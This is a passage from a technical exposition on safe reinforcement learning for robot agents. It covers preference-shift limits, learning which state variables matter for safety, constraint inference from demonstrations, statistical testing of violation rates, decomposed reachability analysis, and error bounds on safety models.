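A designer may have to directly limit changes to variables that aren't stable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes doing this for human preferences. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the shift in any single step and the cumulative shift. Both limits are necessary, since a hundred shifts of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1. If the preferences are hidden, the designer can compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation.

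This turns the problem back into one with a budget, and it requires measuring the distance between preferences but not ranking them. The result depends heavily on the baseline, however, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. Comparing *expected* preferences can also miss large changes. Suppose views run from −1 to 1, and a person who would stay at 0 under the baseline ends up at −1 or 1 with equal probability under the system's policy. The expected view is 0 in both cases, so the measured shift is zero, even though the person is certain to end up at an extreme.

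## Learning the split from data and testing it

So far, a person has supplied the state variables and decided which ones matter for safety. This is hard when the agent sees only camera images or when the designers of a machine don't know all the ways its parts affect each other. An algorithm can instead learn a split from data. Either a person or an algorithm can get the split wrong, so it needs testing before an agent relies on it.

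### Learning which variables influence which

The closure procedure needs a list of each variable's parents. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) extracts such a list from records of an agent's past steps. Its algorithm counts one variable as a parent of another if it helps to predict the other's next value when the action and all other present values are known. For example, if the warehouse robot's attempts to brake fail more often on a wet floor than on a dry one when everything else is the same, the floor is a parent of speed.

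Yu and colleagues prove that this rule finds the right parents if the variables' next values are independent given the present, which the closure proof also assumes. The records also have to contain the relevant situations. If the robot never braked on a wet floor, no algorithm can find the floor's influence in its records. Yu and colleagues also leave influences below a threshold out of their explanations. This makes the explanations easier to read, but in a safety model the same threshold could remove a weak influence that adds up over a run.

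### Separating what the agent can't affect

Another way to divide the state is by what the agent can control. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call part of the state exogenous if neither the agent's actions nor the rest of the state influence it. If w is the exogenous part and k is the rest, then

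P(k′, w′ | k, w, a) = P(w′ | w) P(k′ | k, w, a)

Suppose the reward is also a sum, R₁(w) + R₂(k, w, a). The best achievable total is then V₁(w) + V₂(k, w). No action affects V₁, so a policy that is best for R₂ alone is also best for the whole problem.

This helps because R₁ can hide the effects of the agent's actions. In a mobile phone network, the share of users with low bandwidth depends heavily on how many people are using their phones, so a good setting can look bad at a busy hour. Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator from five days of data on 105 network cells. An agent trained on R₂ reached its final performance in 165 steps. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of that improvement and needed another 90 steps to make the rest.

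To find the exogenous part, their algorithms search for combinations of variables whose next values don't correlate with the action or the rest of the state, given their own present values. They then predict the reward from these combinations and train the agent on the remaining reward. Correlation can miss an influence. If steering left and steering right by the same angle heat a motor equally, the motor's temperature may not correlate with the steering angle that determines it.

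Removing R₁ can also slow learning down. It reduces the variance of the total reward only if

Var(B₁) > −2 Cov(B₁, B₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the totals of the two kinds of reward over a run. In a test problem where the two tended to cancel out, the variance was 0.235 and the right-hand side was 0.388. As the theory predicts, an agent that used the true split learned more slowly than one that used the full reward.

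The same decomposition works for costs, with one difference. An agent that maximizes reward can ignore any part of the reward it can't affect, but a cost budget has to include the costs the agent can't affect. If other vehicles cause 0.04 expected collisions per run whatever the robot does, a budget of 0.1 leaves 0.06 for the robot's own choices.

V₂ still depends on w, so the agent can't stop observing the exogenous variables. The second warehouse robot drives a fixed route, which makes its position exogenous, but our robot needs to know that position to avoid a collision. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) makes the stronger assumption that the exogenous variables don't influence the reward. If collisions don't affect deliveries, the second robot's position also meets this assumption, and a learner could drop it without losing any reward.

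### Representations that drop the hazard

Many methods that learn latent states from images try to keep only what is useful for the task. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts information into four types, according to whether the agent can control it and whether it is related to the reward, and defines useful information as both controllable and reward-relevant. In one of the paper's tests, an earlier method treated a robot's position as noise and the background as signal, while the new method kept only the positions of the robot and its target.

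This works well for the task, but it can remove information that a safety model needs. In the warehouse, the second robot's position is neither controllable nor relevant to deliveries, so a method that follows this definition should discard it as noise. Suppose the second robot is equally likely to be in any of the 100 cells. Without knowing its position, a model can do no better than predict a collision probability of 0.01 for entering any cell. If the second robot is in the next cell, the true probability for entering that cell is 1. Later training on the compressed state cannot correct this error, because that state no longer contains the second robot's position.

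Other methods use different criteria to decide what information to drop. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns without rewards and uses only the controllable part of the latent state to choose actions. According to its description, this approach can't capture things that directly interfere with the task, such as something blocking the view. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) criticizes Denoised MDPs for tending to overlook uncontrollable factors that may affect the reward. Selecting information by controllability or reward relevance can still leave out something the cost depends on, so that has to be checked separately.

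*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, avoids discarding anything. It starts from a pretrained world model and divides the model's latent state into four groups, based on whether they are controllable and whether they are relevant to reward, as in Denoised MDPs. Only the two controllable groups receive the action as an input, and a reward predictor reads only the two reward-relevant groups. All four together must reconstruct the original latent state, so information about the second robot should survive somewhere in them.

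They tested planning on 20 simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. The average score rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten tasks from the training data, and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six variants with a changed background, object or maze. Neither model did meaningfully better than random actions in the four new environments. On one maze, CausalDreamer scored 0.569, below the 0.721 scored by a control model with the same amount of extra training but no division into groups.

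The groups are named for what their designers intended them to contain. But every group is computed from the whole image, which already shows the results of the last action, so an "uncontrollable" group can still encode something the agent controls. Jha and colleagues therefore changed only the background of a scene and found that most of the resulting change stayed out of the reward-relevant groups. A representation that never changed would pass this test too, so a designer of a safety representation should also move only the hazard and check that the representation changes.

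### Adding safety information to the state

Training an agent to predict costs as well as rewards encourages it to keep information about hazards, but early accidents can make it too cautious. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, show this in Island Navigation, a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding water, which brings a penalty and ends the run. They used four versions of the island, with the start, goal and water in different places, so the agent couldn't memorize one route.

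An ordinary learning agent gave every cell a low value estimate, whether or not the cell was near water. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit, which was safe but useless. When the researchers added each cell's distance from the nearest water to the state, the agent learned that cells one step from the water were risky and cells three steps away weren't. It then explored more of the island and found the best policy.

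In this test, the researchers supplied the distance. For larger problems, Mani and colleagues train a network to predict it. After each run, they label every state with the number of steps before the agent next incurred a cost. The network learns the probability of each number, and the agent receives these probabilities as part of its state. They add this safety representation to several existing algorithms, including constrained policy optimization, a standard method for learning within a cost budget. The table compares constrained policy optimization with and without the safety representation.

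| Task | Performance without | Performance with | Harm without | Harm with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | Return 4,154 | Return 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 drops |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate 0.088 | Success rate 0.47 | Total cost 2,715 | Total cost 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | Return 6.25 | Return 11.63 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 per 100 steps |

Performance improved much more than safety did, and results varied widely between training runs. The success rate of 0.47 has a standard deviation of 0.34. The agent still has to cause thousands of accidents in training to provide the data for the network.

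A representation learned on one task sped up learning on a related task. But without further training, it eventually did worse than one learned from scratch, because the hazards were in different places. Mani and colleagues also acknowledge that their method misses distant dangers, such as a hazard at the end of a long one-way track. Shields with a short horizon have the same weakness.

### Inferring the limits from safe demonstrations

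The methods above require observed costs. If nobody can write down or measure the cost, the agent may still be able to learn from people who already work safely. Suppose many drivers take different routes for different reasons but all obey the same safety limits. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer these limits without knowing what each driver wanted.

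The CoCoRL method describes each demonstrator by a list of averages, such as how often the driver speeds or comes close to another car. If the expected cost is a weighted sum of these averages, any mixture of safe policies is also safe. For example, if two policies have expected costs of 0.04 and 0.1, choosing between them by a coin toss gives 0.07. CoCoRL therefore allows every policy whose averages are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages, which means they lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations.

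In the six-state example, let f₀ be the probability that a run includes action a with y = 0, and f₁ the probability that it includes a with y = 1. Suppose three people with different goals demonstrate the task, all staying within the budget of 0.1.

| Demonstrator | f₀ | f₁ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes a with probability 1/9 when y = 0, never when y = 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
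| Takes a only when y = 1, and always then | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mixtures of these three points are exactly the policies with f₀ + f₁ ≤ 0.1, so CoCoRL recovers every safe policy in this problem without being given a cost, a reward or the budget. With only the first two demonstrators, it would forbid a whenever y = 1, which is safe but would make the third demonstrator's task impossible.

The demonstrations need variety, because the agent can only mix behaviors it has seen. Every demonstrator also has to be safe. If a fourth person in the example always took a when y = 0, CoCoRL would accept that person's policy as safe, although its expected cost is 0.9. The demonstrators must also have the same limits, and there must be enough recorded runs to estimate their averages accurately.

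The designer also has to supply the right features. Suppose all the demonstrators drive fast, but only on dry floors. If the features include speed but not whether the floor is wet, the agent will treat driving fast as allowed on wet floors too. Omitting the floor's wetness is the same mistake as leaving a safety variable out of the closure.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a more familiar approach, looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behavior. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can be unsafe, because the best policy within a budget may have to randomize. As with the penalty weights earlier, any reward that makes the second demonstrator's policy optimal also makes it optimal to always take a when y = 0.

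In 10-by-10 grid worlds, CoCoRL stayed safe while methods based on inverse reinforcement learning didn't. In a simulated intersection, it learned to drive safely and well from about 200 demonstrations. It stayed safe when it had to go straight after seeing only left and right turns, and when it had to drive among aggressive drivers after learning among cautious ones. Part of this safety came from a fallback: if the search failed to find a policy in the allowed set, the car waited before the intersection and received no reward.

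#### When the agent sees the rewards but not the costs

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) doesn't require a list of features. The agent sees the task rewards but not the costs. A network estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. In states the network rates as unlikely, the agent receives less task reward and also a penalty.

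The experiments used 40 recorded human runs for each of four simulated tasks, and no run incurred a safety cost. The table compares these runs with the new method, SafeQIL, and with an ordinary agent that ignores safety.

| Task | Ordinary agent's cost | SafeQIL cost | SafeQIL reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Staying inside a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
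| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced costs by 30% to 93%, but it never came close to the demonstrators' cost of zero, and its reward was negative on two tasks. Forty safe runs show where people went, but not whether they avoided the other states because those were dangerous or because they had no reason to go there.

### Testing for hidden dependencies

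Whether a person or an algorithm produced the split, it implies that once the safety variables and the action are fixed, changing a task-only variable doesn't change what happens to the safety variables or the cost. A tester can check this directly:

1. Put the system in a state with chosen values of the safety variables.
2. Choose a fixed sequence of actions.
3. Run it many times with one value of a task-only variable, and many times with another.
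4. Compare the costs and the values of the safety variables at every step.
5. Repeat for the other task-only variables, other starting states and other sequences.

The tester must fix the actions, because if the agent chose its own, changing the target shelf would change the robot's route, and the target would wrongly look like a safety variable. The tester should also set the task-only variable deliberately instead of comparing past runs in which it happened to differ. Late parcels are more common when the floor is wet, so in old records a late parcel might seem to lengthen the braking distance. Following each run for several steps helps reveal slow influences, such as a heavy load that gradually heats the brakes.

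The number of runs limits what the test can detect. Suppose braking fails with probability 0.01 when the robot is empty and 0.03 when it is full. With 300 runs in each condition, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference less than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 760 runs in each condition. The 5% level also means that 200 comparisons will produce about ten false alarms. Repeating the flagged comparisons with new data is better than setting a stricter threshold, which would make real influences harder to detect.

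Some dependencies appear only when several variables change together. If the robot's brakes weaken only when it carries all ten parcels, adding one parcel to an empty robot won't reveal the problem. Testing 300 random loads would probably miss it too, because only one of the 1,024 possible combinations includes every parcel, and the chance of never trying it is about 75%. A tester who deliberately includes the full load will find the problem immediately.

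The procedure also requires control over the safety variables, or at least a reliable record of them, so it can't be used for hazards that the sensors can't detect.

### What 300 runs without harm show

A tester can also run the complete agent and count violations. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 for n = 300 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01. So 300 runs without a violation support an upper limit of about 1% with 95% confidence. A single violation in those 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

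The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose all 300 runs took place on a dry floor, while the floor will be wet in 10% of real runs. The test doesn't rule out an accident in every wet run, so the limit on the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.11.

The runs must also be independent. If the tester does 30 runs on each of ten days, and the weather determines whether all of a day's runs are safe, the test has only ten independent observations. The upper limit on the share of harmful days is then about 26%.

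Repeating the test until the agent passes defeats its purpose. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a violation. If its developers retest it after each of a series of changes that leave that rate unchanged, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

### Safe subsystems that share a control

Engineers often test or analyze each part of a system separately, but here every part can pass while the whole system fails. Suppose a robot is rolling down a ramp toward another robot. Each action has one safety margin for distance and another for brake temperature, and a negative margin means harm.

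| Action | Distance margin | Temperature margin | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Brake gently | −1 | 4 | −1 |

The robot has only one brake, and the best margin it can achieve is −1, so the state is unsafe. But analyzing distance and temperature separately makes the state look safe. The distance analysis gives a safe action with a margin of 3, the temperature analysis gives one with a margin of 4, and combining the two results gives a margin of 3.

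This problem arises in reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a system can't avoid harm. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, split the system into smaller subsystems. One example is a car moving at constant speed, described by its east-west position, north-south position and heading. Each position changes according to the heading alone, so the car can be split into two subsystems, each containing one position and the heading, though both depend on the same steering wheel. With 100 grid points per variable, the full problem has a million points, while the two subsystems have 20,000 in total.

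Whether the results combine exactly depends on how harm occurs. If harm at the end of the period requires both subsystems to be in their danger zones, a state is hopeless when

every action puts both subsystems in danger

That is the same as saying that each subsystem, taken alone, is in danger under every action, so separate calculations give the right answer. If danger in either subsystem is enough for harm, a state is hopeless when

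every action puts at least one subsystem in danger

Separate calculations for each subsystem find only the states where the *same* subsystem is in danger under every action. They miss states like that of the robot on the ramp, where hard braking endangers one subsystem and gentle braking endangers the other. This problem does not arise when each subsystem has its own control.

Harm that can happen at any time is harder to handle than harm that can happen only at the end. A car might pass an obstacle's east-west position at one moment and its north-south position at another without ever hitting it. Intersecting the two separate results would count this as a collision, a cautious error.

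Engineers call the missed states "leaking corners". He, Mariappan and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, define a leaking corner as a difference between the recombined values and those of the full system. In a poster about the work, He and colleagues attribute leaking corners to inconsistent controls, where the subsystems rely on different actions in the same state. They prove a condition that every leaking corner must meet and use it to correct the values locally, without having to find them all first or solve the full problem again. Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) provide a check that can establish that a plan combining several goals and limits has no leaking corners.

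In a small problem, the designer can forbid every state in which no single action satisfies all the subsystems. Any action that might lead to a forbidden state then becomes unsafe too, which can leave other states without a safe action. The designer therefore has to repeat the check until there are no new states to forbid. Otherwise, the robot may start down the ramp because each subsystem still has a safe action at the top.

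### How much damage a wrong safety model can do

Even if the safety variables are the right ones, the model's transition probabilities for them may be slightly wrong. Suppose these probabilities are within e of the true ones in total variation for every state and action, so the two differ by at most e on the probability of any event. Suppose also that the cost at each step is between 0 and 1, the model's costs are right, and the policy uses only the safety variables.

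Let dₜ be the total variation distance between the true and predicted probabilities of the safety state at step t. The starting state is known, so d₁ = 0. Each transition adds an error of at most e to the error already there, so

dₜ₊₁ ≤ dₜ + e, and therefore dₜ ≤ (t − 1)e

Since costs are between 0 and 1, the predicted cost at step t is wrong by at most dₜ. Adding up the H steps gives

error in expected total cost ≤ e × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/2

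With e = 0.01 and H = 15, this is 0.01 × 105 = 1.05, more than ten times a budget of 0.1. A policy with a predicted cost of 0.05 could have a true cost of 1.10. To keep the error below 0.05 over 15 steps, e would have to be less than 0.0005.

The true error can come close to the bound. Suppose that at each step the robot has a 0.01 probability of getting stuck in a place where it incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, and the model leaves this out. The expected cost over 15 steps is then about 1.01, while the model predicts 0. The growth is quadratic because early errors affect every later step. If harm counts only once per run, the error is at most e(H − 1), or 0.14 here.

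An omitted safety variable can make e much larger than it looks. In the earlier braking example, the model uses an average failure probability of 0.039, which matches the data perfectly for a single attempt. But the true probability on a wet floor is 0.3, so e is at least 0.26.

The bound also fails if the policy uses task-only variables. In the six-state example, the safety model is exact, so e = 0. But a designer who assumes that y = 0 half the time predicts an expected cost of 0.5 for always taking the rewarded action, when the true figure is 0.9.

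### Why reward can lead the agent to the errors

Testers often measure a model's average error on data from an old policy, but the bound depends on the largest error anywhere. Suppose the model is right except about one shortcut, where the true probability of an accident is 0.3 and the model predicts 0. If the old policy took the shortcut in 1% of its runs, the average error was 0.003 per run. A new policy that maximizes reward will take the shortcut every time because it looks fast and safe, which raises the average error to 0.3 per run.

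The agent can find the model's errors without looking for them. It will avoid a dangerous shortcut that the model describes correctly, but may take one that the model wrongly treats as safe. So among the actions the model permits, the most rewarding are more likely than average to be permitted by mistake.

Random errors have the same effect. Suppose ten routes each have a true accident probability of 0.05, and a designer tests each one 20 times. The chance that a given route has no accidents in its test is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the ten has none. An agent that picks the route with the lowest estimated risk will therefore almost always pick one with an estimated risk of zero, although its true risk is still 0.05.

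Papadopoulos and Vouros discuss this problem for states whose safety is uncertain. In their method, a state with a 0.5 probability of belonging to the demonstrations contributes half its task reward plus half of a penalty of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If its task reward is 1, the total is about 0.15, and the agent prefers a familiar state worth 1. If its task reward is 10, the total is about 4.65, and the agent prefers the uncertain state. They therefore push the estimated value of an unfamiliar state down toward that of a demonstrated one. CoCoRL avoids the problem by allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behavior. The sample-based shields described earlier instead assume the worst probabilities that the data allow.

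Even with these precautions, it is not safe to reuse old test results after further training. The 300 runs are evidence about the policy that produced them, and a new policy may spend its time in states that the old one hardly visited. A tester can find some of the safety model's errors before the real agent does by training a second agent in a simulator to seek out the states where the model's predictions are worst.
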